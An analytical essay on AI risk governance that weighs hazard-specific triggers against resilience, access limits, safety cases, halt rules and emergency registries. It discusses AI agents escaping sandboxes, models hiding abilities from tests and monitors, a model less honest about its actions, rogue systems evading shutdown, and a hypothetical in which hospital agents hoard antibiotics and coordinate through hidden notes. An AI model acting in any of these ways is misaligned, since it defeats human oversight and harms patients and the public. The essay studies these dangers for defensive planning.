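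The best reply is that developers can learn from near misses as well as disasters. Engineers can study how an agent tried to leave its sandbox even if it failed and harmed nobody. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend detecting near misses so that people can impose controls before a dangerous system reaches a critical stage. This works only if companies look for near misses, report them and act on them, but OpenAI's July breach came after several weeks of warnings. The condition therefore holds for weaknesses that small and large failures share, such as excessive permissions, but not for a danger that first appears at full scale.

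### A model of triggers and resilience

A simple formula shows how much the disagreement depends on irreversible harm. Let *q* be the share of expected harm from AI that triggers cover, and *a* the fraction of that share that they stop. Let *u* be the share of harm that is irreversible, and *r* the fraction of the rest that resilience removes. Then:

Remaining harm = (1 − *qa*) × (1 − *r*(1 − *u*))

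Suppose triggers cover 60% of expected harm and stop 90% of what they cover, and resilience removes 70% of reversible harm. Triggers then prevent 54% of expected harm (0.6 × 0.9). Resilience alone prevents 56% if 20% of harm is irreversible (0.7 × 0.8), but only 14% if 80% is irreversible (0.7 × 0.2).

| Harm remaining | 20% of harm irreversible | 80% of harm irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers alone | 46% | 46% |
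| Resilience alone | 44% | 86% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

With these invented figures, resilience alone does better than triggers alone only if less than about 23% of harm is irreversible. The combination does better than either in both columns, partly because the formula ignores cost, so an extra layer can never make things worse. A supporter of the strong conclusion could reply that developers have limited budgets and should spend the money for triggers on resilience instead. But even if that made resilience perfect (*r* = 1), resilience alone would just match the combination in the first column, and in the second it would leave 80% of the harm, compared with 40% for the combination.

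The irreversible share, *u*, is hard to estimate because rare disasters may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose AI causes 100 repairable incidents a year, costing $10 million each, and carries a 1% yearly chance of an irreversible disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected yearly losses are $1 billion from the incidents and $10 billion from the disaster. About 91% of the expected harm is therefore irreversible, but an estimate of *u* based on a single year's incidents would be zero in 99 years out of 100.

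The formula also assumes that irreversible harm is spread evenly between listed and unlisted hazards. Suppose half of all harm is irreversible. If it is spread evenly, combining triggers with resilience leaves 30% of the total harm. If 70% of the harm from listed hazards is irreversible, but only 20% of the harm from unlisted ones, the combination leaves 22%, because triggers prevent most of the harm that resilience can't repair. If the figures are 20% for listed hazards and 95% for unlisted ones, it leaves 41%. Developers therefore benefit from listing their most irreversible hazards, as they have tried to do with biological weapons, but they can't list hazards they haven't thought of.

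A further assumption is that triggers and resilience fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume this, even when separate teams developed the components. A model that hides a dangerous ability during testing might also hide its misuse of that ability from monitors. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a model could defeat both kinds of protection, the harm remaining with both in place would rise from 20% to 28% in the first column. A developer could reduce this dependence by using monitors that don't rely on the same methods as its capability tests.

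### Whether a safety net encourages risk

The formula also assumes the total amount of danger stays constant, but developers who trust their ability to recover may take more risks. A company might release a model earlier because it can withdraw it, or give an agent more permissions because its actions are monitored. Geer, discussing widely adopted technologies, quotes a description of "each new success breeding more ambitious attempts" until a final, often catastrophic, failure.

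On the figures above, if 20% of harm is irreversible, adding resilience to triggers is worthwhile unless it leads developers to create more than about 2.3 times as much danger as before. If 80% is irreversible, a 16% increase in danger would cancel the benefit. These thresholds don't show how developers would behave, but they suggest that overconfidence matters most when recovery can undo little of the harm.

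Wildavsky would have welcomed some of the extra risk, because he judged policies by their net benefit and thought that experiments made people safer in the long run. A company that releases a useful medical model sooner because it has good monitoring may save lives. His argument is less persuasive when the company keeps most of the profit and other people bear most of the harm.

Triggers can encourage risk too. Staff may treat a model that falls just below a threshold as safe, even though the test was uncertain and covered only the listed hazards. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer triggers over resilience, but it does show why a developer shouldn't relax either because it has the other. A developer could ignore its recovery plans when deciding whether to release a model whose worst plausible harm is irreversible. For other models, it could count only recovery measures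 that have worked in a drill.

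## Resilience to AI harm outside the laboratory

A developer can practise withdrawing a model from its own servers, but most of the harm from a misused model would happen outside its control, in hospitals, water companies and homes. Societal resilience is the ability of these wider systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts guided, ends its discussion of risk management with this subject.

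The four abilities are close to those in NIST's definition of cyber resilience, but many separate organizations have to supply them. A hospital might resist an AI-assisted cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It might absorb the attack by isolating infected machines while backup equipment keeps the wards running, and recover by restoring its records from offline copies. A regulator might be responsible for adaptation, collecting reports of attacks and rewarding better security. One organization's preparations can also fail because another organization is unprepared. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail, so flight delays continued.

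Plans for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is not. There is very little evidence of how well any resilience measure works against harm from AI, so the case for these measures rests mainly on experience with natural disasters, epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

If-then commitments try to control which models developers build and who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures "capability-modifying". They argue for more work on adaptation, which reduces the harm expected from a capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. They say that safeguards fail and that restrictions also block good uses, such as a student's questions about viruses. They also argue that as training gets cheaper,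 more people can afford to train a dangerous model, so regulators have to watch more people. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much.

Adaptation can interrupt the harm at several points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, trying to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping its employees' contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. As a defence, it might train staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents on its servers, so that the buyer can't rely on what the thief sells. The approval rule and the false documents resemble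 what security engineers call least privilege and deception.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring the results. This process begins with a threat model, so adaptation still needs a list of threats. But people can improve the list after a model's release, as they see how others use the model and what goes wrong. That helps only if they can trace harm to AI. Doing so may be harder than tracing lung disease to smoking, and governments took decades to act on smoking.

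The faster a capability spreads, the less time society has to prepare. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying open releases.

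Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million at first, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. A group with $1 million could train its own after four years, which gives society a four-year buffer to prepare. But if a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model after one year, the buffer lasts only that year, and a vaccine factory that takes three years to build will be two years late. If a thief published the first model's weights, the buffer could end on the first day.

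Toner rejects the alternative of trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading indefinitely. She imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because its soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people may misuse AI but stresses how much nuclear controls have required, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium.

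These are good reasons to doubt permanent restriction, but they don't show that the buffer will be long enough. Toner concedes that she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also excludes AI systems that escape human control from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but not to machines more capable than themselves.

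Under Toner's proposal, hospitals and governments can also use the results of capability tests to learn when the buffer has begun. In 2025, she judged that it had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

### A biological attack with an unlisted pathogen

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a virus, orders DNA for it from a commercial supplier, and releases it in a city. Defenders have several chances to prevent or limit the harm, and some of those chances depend on the virus being on a list.

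The supplier may compare the order with a catalogue of dangerous genetic sequences. This is signature-based detection applied to DNA, so a dangerous sequence unlike any in the catalogue may get through. The supplier can also check who is buying and why. This check works for any pathogen, but a dishonest scientist with a genuine laboratory might pass it, much as the dishonest branch manager at Randstad would have passed a check on her login.

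A surveillance network that looks for unusual clusters of illness might detect a new disease that laboratory tests for named diseases won't identify. But the network will also raise false alarms, and a disease that begins like influenza could spread for weeks before it looked unusual.

Stockpiled vaccines and drugs mostly work against particular pathogens. Toner therefore suggests investing in broader treatments, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and in the ability to expand production of a new vaccine quickly. She notes that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers her suggestions as a sketch. Zaremba's article for the OpenAI Foundation, *Resilience in the age of AI*, also prioritises defences that don't depend on the pathogen, including protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air.

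| Measure | Against an unlisted pathogen | What planners must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing DNA orders with a catalogue | May miss it | Which sequences are dangerous |
| Checking who is ordering DNA | Helps | What an honest customer looks like |
| Tests for named diseases | Miss it | Which diseases to test for |
| Watching for unusual clusters of illness | May detect it | How much illness is normal |
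| Stockpiled vaccines and specific drugs | Probably don't help | Which pathogen to expect |
| Masks and cleaner indoor air | Help if it spreads through the air | How it is likely to spread |
| Rapid vaccine production | Helps after a delay | How to make vaccines of a suitable type |

Even the general measures rest on assumptions that can be wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government hadn't prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. Advice to stay at home when ill does little against such a virus. Masks and cleaner air would still help if people used them before they felt ill.

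General measures can also give people more time to develop specific ones. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. A single case then leads to 6,561 new cases in the eighth round, 40 days later. If masks and cleaner air halve the number of people each person infects, the eighth round has only about 26 new cases. This assumes the precautions are in place from the first day, before anyone knows there is an epidemic, which gives permanent air cleaning an advantage over masks stored in a warehouse. Even with both measures, people could die before a vaccine arrived, so developers still need a trigger for this hazard.

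### Rating responses against varied scenarios

A government can't prepare separately for every AI disaster it can imagine. It can rank them by likelihood and harm and start at the top, but the rankings leave out some risks. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

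In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose starting crisis planning from what the government can do. They use "capability" for a government's ability rather than an AI model's, and define each one by an action and its target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For example, planners can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. They can do this without deciding how likely the escape is.

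Mengesha and colleagues start with a set of scenarios, which they choose for variety because 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier American exercise involved terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They sort the scenarios in each class of threat by three two-way distinctions. For biological attacks, these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user is authorized, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, which gives eight combinations to look for. The library has just under 30 scenarios in four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI-enabled concentration of power.

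For each pairing of capability and scenario, raters then judge whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how effective it would be and how much its use would harm others. A government can search the ratings, for example, for capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

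The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team rated each at most twice. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios needed few. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99% chance for each. A government that prepares for loss of control piecemeal might therefore gain little until it had nearly finished.

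Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat this result as tentative. The count could rise when someone rates the other 52 capabilities. It could also fall, because the raters assumed that the earlier steps supporting each capability were missing, which may have made some capabilities look more indispensable than they are. Other raters might also find substitutes for some of them.

A second tentative finding is that mobilizing institutions and organizing joint international action came near the top under almost every set of priorities, so a government could work on them before settling how much risk to accept. Choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis costs little. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Good coordination helps in most crises but seldom changes their course, so mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios,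 while containing deployed systems qualified in 32%.

The method reduces the need for a complete list of threats without removing it. The power to order a cloud company to shut down a model can be used in a scenario nobody wrote, but planners who wrote different scenarios might never have noticed that their government lacked it. Not weighting scenarios by likelihood doesn't make the process neutral either, since a library full of cyberattacks would favour defences against cyberattacks. The method assesses what governments need, not what any particular government has, and it sets no triggers for when a government should start paying for a capability.

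### Managing a loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control. His plan covers incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible, and he divides them by cause.

In an accidental incident, many AI systems might interact too quickly for people to oversee, as automated traders can in a stock market. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically when activity passes a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have similar devices. In an adversarial incident, a system deliberately resists control, so officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that it worked. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. The next level cuts off groups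 of data centres or parts of the internet, and the last shuts down power and industrial production.

He distinguishes containing a rogue system from neutralizing it. If officials reconnect a network while copies of the system survive on it, they undo the containment. OpenAI made a smaller version of this mistake in July, when it repaired a server but restarted the same models.

Shutting down computer networks or electrical power to contain an AI can itself cause a disaster. Food and medicine reach shops and hospitals through supply chains that depend on these networks, and some patients need electrically powered equipment to stay alive. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that societies need resilience to their own containment measures, including reserves of food and medicines and backup power. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people could survive it.

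Suppose a rogue system would do $1 trillion of damage unless officials shut down the country's networks for a week, and the shutdown would certainly work. If the shutdown would cost $50 billion, it is worth ordering only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 5%. If preparation reduces the cost to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1%. But 99 out of 100 shutdowns ordered at that threshold would be unnecessary, and the public might not tolerate a second one. Better detection would therefore be very valuable, but Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification.

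He suggests that strong preparations might also deter an AI system from trying to take control, because its chances of success would be harder to calculate. This is speculative. A system that knew about the preparations might instead wait longer or attack the shutdown controls first.

A more basic objection is that no such plan could work. Gruetzemacher says these incidents have received little study because people assume nobody could manage them, a view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. On this view, people would have no chance against a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, because it could predict the escalation plan and stay hidden until the plan was useless.

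Gruetzemacher replies that people don't have to outsmart such a system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that it can't overcome. Robots could have hardware that shuts them down unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can disable. A system that couldn't break these defences would have to try something less certain to work, such as persuading the people who hold the codes.

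This is a good argument against complete fatalism, but it again requires a complete list. Gruetzemacher himself says that defenders would need to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, and missing just one would be enough for the system to prevent recovery. He also calls resilience highly tractable, which is easier to accept for food reserves than for new hardware in every robot in every country. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right about the most capable systems imaginable. Their view is less persuasive for systems like the agents of July 2026, which evaded their developer's controls for days but still depended on computers that people could switch off.

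### Measuring whether a country is ready

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's resilience with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including medical stockpiles and how quickly organizations install software fixes. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as DNA screening and training security specialists.

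A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, pointed to some gaps, including in medical stockpiles and preparation for chemical and biological attacks. It couldn't show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough and many of the available figures were rankings. A country can rank above most others and still be unprepared.

Some indicators are also only rough proxies. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a code-sharing website, but many of those users have never worked in security. Exercises would give better evidence. In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its crisis-response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the assessment. But officials would learn most by switching something off and timing the recovery,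 as with a company's backups.

Simons and colleagues adapt the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, and try it on Microsoft's public documents. A company adds to society's vulnerability when hospitals or power companies come to depend on its agents. It can add to coping capacity by giving customers tools that detect failures, and to adaptive capacity by sharing what it learns from those failures. Public documents mainly show what a company says it does, so an assessor would also need to know whether customers use the tools and whether the tools work.

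### Who pays for resilience

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made resilience one of its main programmes. Zaremba says the programme will initially cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He says the Foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants. It expects to invest $25 billion in the coming years, but that sum also covers medical research, and he doesn't say how much will go to resilience.

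Simons and colleagues raise the possible objection that this kind of talk treats the technology as inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to live with it. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* gives the objection some support. It warns that AI-enabled attacks will soon become much more common and sophisticated, and asks every organization to treat its defences almost as urgently as an incident in progress. It says governments should cover the cost for essential services that can't afford this. It also says AI companies should help with funding, training and access to their models, but doesn't name an amount.

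Suppose a developer expects to make $2 billion from releasing a model, and the release forces 10,000 hospitals to spend an extra $300,000 each on security, or $3 billion in total. The release might still be worthwhile if the model's users gain enough, but the developer has no financial reason to find out. If all of the Foundation's $130 million went to these hospitals, each would receive $13,000.

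OpenAI has a partial answer. Cyber capabilities are advancing worldwide, so hospitals would face better-equipped attackers even if one developer held back. Many of the weaknesses, such as unpatched software and excessive permissions, are also old problems that hospitals should have fixed anyway. But worldwide progress is a reason to divide the cost among developers rather than charge it to hospitals. And although hospitals were already responsible for the overdue work, that doesn't make them responsible for the cost of doing it in a hurry.

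Zaremba's own history of electricity also supports asking more of the companies that profit from AI. He credits electricity's safety to insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and electrical codes, as well as public investment. The people who made or installed the equipment, not households, were responsible for many of those safeguards.

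## Commitments that do not have to name the hazard

An electrical code can require a circuit breaker in every house without predicting which appliance will catch fire. AI developers could similarly promise, or regulators could require them, to limit what every model can reach, to proceed only with an argument that a model is safe, to stop work when something goes wrong, or to file emergency plans. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the research institute MIRI, compares AI development to crossing a minefield, where a developer also has to avoid the mines it can't yet detect. MIRI judges that most developers' frameworks deal better with the hazards they can detect.

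### Standing limits on access

Standing limits apply least privilege to every AI system, however harmless it looks in tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, develops this approach. It focuses on three things that people can decide in advance. The deployment context is a system's intended use and surroundings, its affordances are its means of affecting the world, and its permissions are what it may do with them. An agent that books travel for the accounting firm might have a payment card as an affordance and permission to spend $2,000 a day.

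They chose these because researchers don't yet understand which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. The $2,000 limit works whether the agent has a goal of its own or has misread a date. Stix and colleagues expect occasional malfunctions like the misread date even if developers learn to give AI systems the right goals.

Limits of this kind are fairly easy to check, because an auditor can attempt a forbidden payment without understanding the model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has its strongest models continually try to escape from its research network. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, still reported several new vulnerabilities in October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

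Whoever sets the limits must know the task and how a system could exceed those limits. The playbook also asks organizations to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which no one could do for something as general as an internet connection. Organizations don't need such a list to answer its simpler question of whether the task needs the affordance at all. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

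It adopted that rule after weaker limits had failed. On 20 September, a model in training exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. (Singh dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October fits the later date.)

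People can also loosen the limits. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and code. Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to widen permissions, and they warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting more. A developer could require a second person to approve each new permission, though fatigue could weaken that check.

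OpenAI's limits still depend partly on measured capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the strictest controls apply to cyber-related work and to Astra models, because those models might reach the critical level for cyber capability. Reserving the strictest controls for these cases saves money, but if tests miss a model's dangerous abilities, that model may get weaker containment.

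Access limits offer little protection against harmful advice. A model that can only answer questions has almost no permissions, but a terrorist might still learn from it.

### No safety case, no training run

Default deny for AI would mean that a developer could not train or release a model without an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment.

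OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to argue about rigorously. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before either kind of deployment.

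*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a later discovery undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to pause all related runs.

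If the dissenter and the three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a missing hazard, at least one of them would notice it 76% of the time. But they work for the same company and read the same document, so the real figure is probably lower.

Outsiders could notice what a company misses. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

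Whether a safety case needs a list of hazards depends on its argument. One approach is to argue that each hazard is unlikely, as in the worked example by Feakins and colleagues, which covers two named hazardous events. Such a case is only as complete as its list. Suppose it covers nine hazards and correctly gives each a 0.1% chance, for a total of about 0.9%. If a tenth hazard that nobody considered has a 5% chance, the true total is about 5.9%.

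OpenAI's guidelines show some of this weakness. For example, they require monitoring that catches known types of misbehaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi comments on how the guidelines deal with remaining risks and worries about "the enumeration pattern".

An alternative is to argue from containment, by showing that the model can't reach anything it could damage. This requires a list of routes out of the network, which is shorter but can also have gaps, as the July intrusion and the DNS error both showed. The argument is much less useful after release, because customers want agents that can reach their files and accounts.

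A comparison with an earlier model needs neither list. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. Nobody had to name the disaster that might follow. However, if reviewers let each new model be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one they started from.

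So most safety cases will contain some list of hazards, but they shift the burden of proof to the company, which has to persuade reviewers that it searched well enough. Under a capability trigger, an employee who suspects that the company has missed a hazard has to persuade it to add one. The shift helps only if reviewers are willing to refuse approval and have a standard to judge by. MIRI complains that none of the existing frameworks specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable.

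A regulator would also have to say when a new case is due. OpenAI has proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of general capability. It would base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so nobody would have to name a hazard to start the review. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle how the rule would be enforced.

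### Halting work after an event

A developer could also promise to stop when a specified event occurs, such as a model crossing a boundary or behaving in a way nobody can explain. OpenAI already has rules like this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI's "Control Room" system can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of staff ordering a halt, but under the 30-minute rule staff may take much longer than that to give the order.

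The developer has to know where its boundaries are and detect when a model crosses one, but it doesn't need to know what the model would have done next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's tests had not captured. They paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The episode shows that a halt can work against an unlisted problem. It is weaker evidence for a binding rule, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a rule required the pause.

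These commitments need precise wording. Two engineers with the same log could agree on whether the rule "Stop if a training machine connects to the internet" had been triggered. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop when continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but outsiders could hardly ever prove that it had broken this promise. "Unexplained behaviour" has a similar problem, because a clever engineer can offer an explanation for almost anything. A stricter rule could treat behaviour as unexplained until researchers have reproduced it and made it disappear by changing its suspected cause. OpenAI's guidelines already call for experiments of this kind after serious incidents.

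If the rule covers too much, false alarms and minor violations will bring research to a standstill. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If each notice had required a separate halt as long as September's, the halts would have added up to 1,100 days, or about three years. Many of the notices may have concerned the same episodes, but the size of a halt should still match the event. A suspicious run might halt only that run, while an escape could halt every run that uses the same model.

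thezvi wants attempts to count as incidents even when the safeguards block them. Suppose each escape attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If only successes count, a model will make 199 failed attempts on average before anything stops it. If attempts count, work stops at the first one, and 99.5% of the time the model is still inside. The difficulty is that an agent may also contact a forbidden address because it is looking for an ordinary piece of software. Someone has to judge what it was trying to do, which makes the rule vague again.

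Event triggers also reward poor monitoring, because a company that monitors badly will record fewer violations and lose less time than a careful competitor. Regulators could reduce this advantage by testing the monitoring with staged violations and requiring records that nobody can alter, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend. California law already includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues. A legal duty to halt would go further, and would need to cover models still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its duties under Californian and European law, applies to released models and to only some risks from internal ones.

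An event trigger can't prevent the first event, so it is a poor defence against irreversible harm.

### Plans filed before an emergency

Outside organizations may have to act as well. If a model copies itself to rented computers, the developer can stop its own training runs, but only the cloud provider can switch off the copies. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to prepare for such cases. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside.

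The authority would compare the filings and look for gaps. A developer might assume in its plan that the cloud provider will disconnect a customer within an hour, while the provider's plan requires a court order. Without the registry, the two might not discover the conflict until the emergency. Officials could share the scenarios widely but restrict access to the plans, which would be useful to attackers.

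Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in this preparation because they pay for it while the benefits spread across society. Suppose a cloud provider could spend $20 million on an emergency team that would save 50 organizations, including itself, $2 million each. The team would save $100 million in total, but the provider would lose $18 million by paying for it alone, so each organization would rather another one paid.

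Companies also have reasons to keep their intentions vague. A published plan reduces their freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors, and it costs money to write and update. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate agreements in which players who preferred to cooperate stopped investing when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was. AI developers face similar uncertainty, which is a reason to share their plans with one another.

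He suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing. Organizations could also post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised. The bond would have to be large. If keeping its promise would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and the authority would detect a broken promise 40% of the time, only a bond above $125 million would make keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it.

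The registry again depends on a list, this time of scenarios. A company can't forfeit a bond for ignoring an emergency that isn't in any plan. Mengesha acknowledges that the library could be too narrow or too broad, that interested parties could capture the panel, and that organizations could file plans they can't carry out. He replies that it is better to start with an imperfect registry than to wait for a perfect one. That is probably true if the authority holds regular drills. Without them, officials could mistake having plans for being ready, which he also warns about.

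He still considers prevention the better investment against existential risk and doesn't offer the registry as a substitute for it. The registry is useful against an unlisted hazard because some knowledge carries over from one emergency to another, such as whom to call and who can order a shutdown.

### One unlisted hazard under each design

Suppose 2,000 hospitals let copies of an AI model order their medicines, and suppliers have a million doses of a scarce antibiotic. An agent gets a better rating when its hospital never runs out, so some agents start reserving 400 extra doses each. They leave notes in the comment box on suppliers' order forms, telling other agents how to do the same. On the first day, 20 agents reserve 8,000 extra doses. After a month, all 2,000 agents hold a total of 800,000 extra doses, and patients at other hospitals are going without because of a hazard nobody had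 listed.

| Design | Extra doses on the first day | Extra doses after a month | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | 8,000 | 800,000 | Whether anyone tests for hoarding |
| Access limits | 2,000 | 200,000 | Whether each agent has a suitable limit on quantity |
| Safety case | 0 to 8,000 | 0 to 800,000 | Whether reviewers ask what happens when many agents buy at once |
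| Event trigger | Up to 8,000 | 8,000 to 800,000 | Whether monitors notice the notes |
| Response registry | 8,000 | Up to 800,000, then fewer | Whether an existing plan covers shortages |

The model doesn't activate the capability trigger, because it doesn't exceed any threshold for weapons, hacking or AI research. Even if somebody had suggested the hazard, it might not have qualified for tracking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities only if their risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The shortage builds up over weeks, and nobody has a measure for it.

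A limit of 100 extra doses per hospital cuts the hoard by three-quarters on both dates. Whoever sets the limit needs to know how much antibiotic a hospital normally uses, but doesn't need to foresee hoarding. A general permission to order medicines wouldn't help, since every order would comply with it.

The safety case has the widest range of results. A case that goes through known hazards one at a time would probably pass. But if the developer has evidence from only 50 hospitals, strict reviewers could approve the model for just those 50, which would limit the hoard to 20,000 doses.

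An event trigger could stop the agents on the first day if the developer had forbidden them to exchange messages and was watching the comment box. Otherwise it might not stop them until the third or fourth week, after pharmacists had complained and someone had traced the shortage to the agents. The hospitals would then need people who could still order medicines by hand.

The registry changes nothing on the first day. After a month, a plan written for a cyberattack on drug suppliers might help officials cancel the reservations in two days instead of two weeks, although no company would have promised to act in this case. That would return the doses to the suppliers, but it couldn't help a patient who had already died without treatment.

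A combination does better than any of these designs alone. With the limit of 100 doses and monitors that spot the notes on the first day, the agents would hold at most 2,000 extra doses. The designs rank differently if the harm comes all at once. If the agents had published every patient's prescriptions on their first morning, only limiting what they could read or send, or refusing to approve the agents, could have kept the records private.
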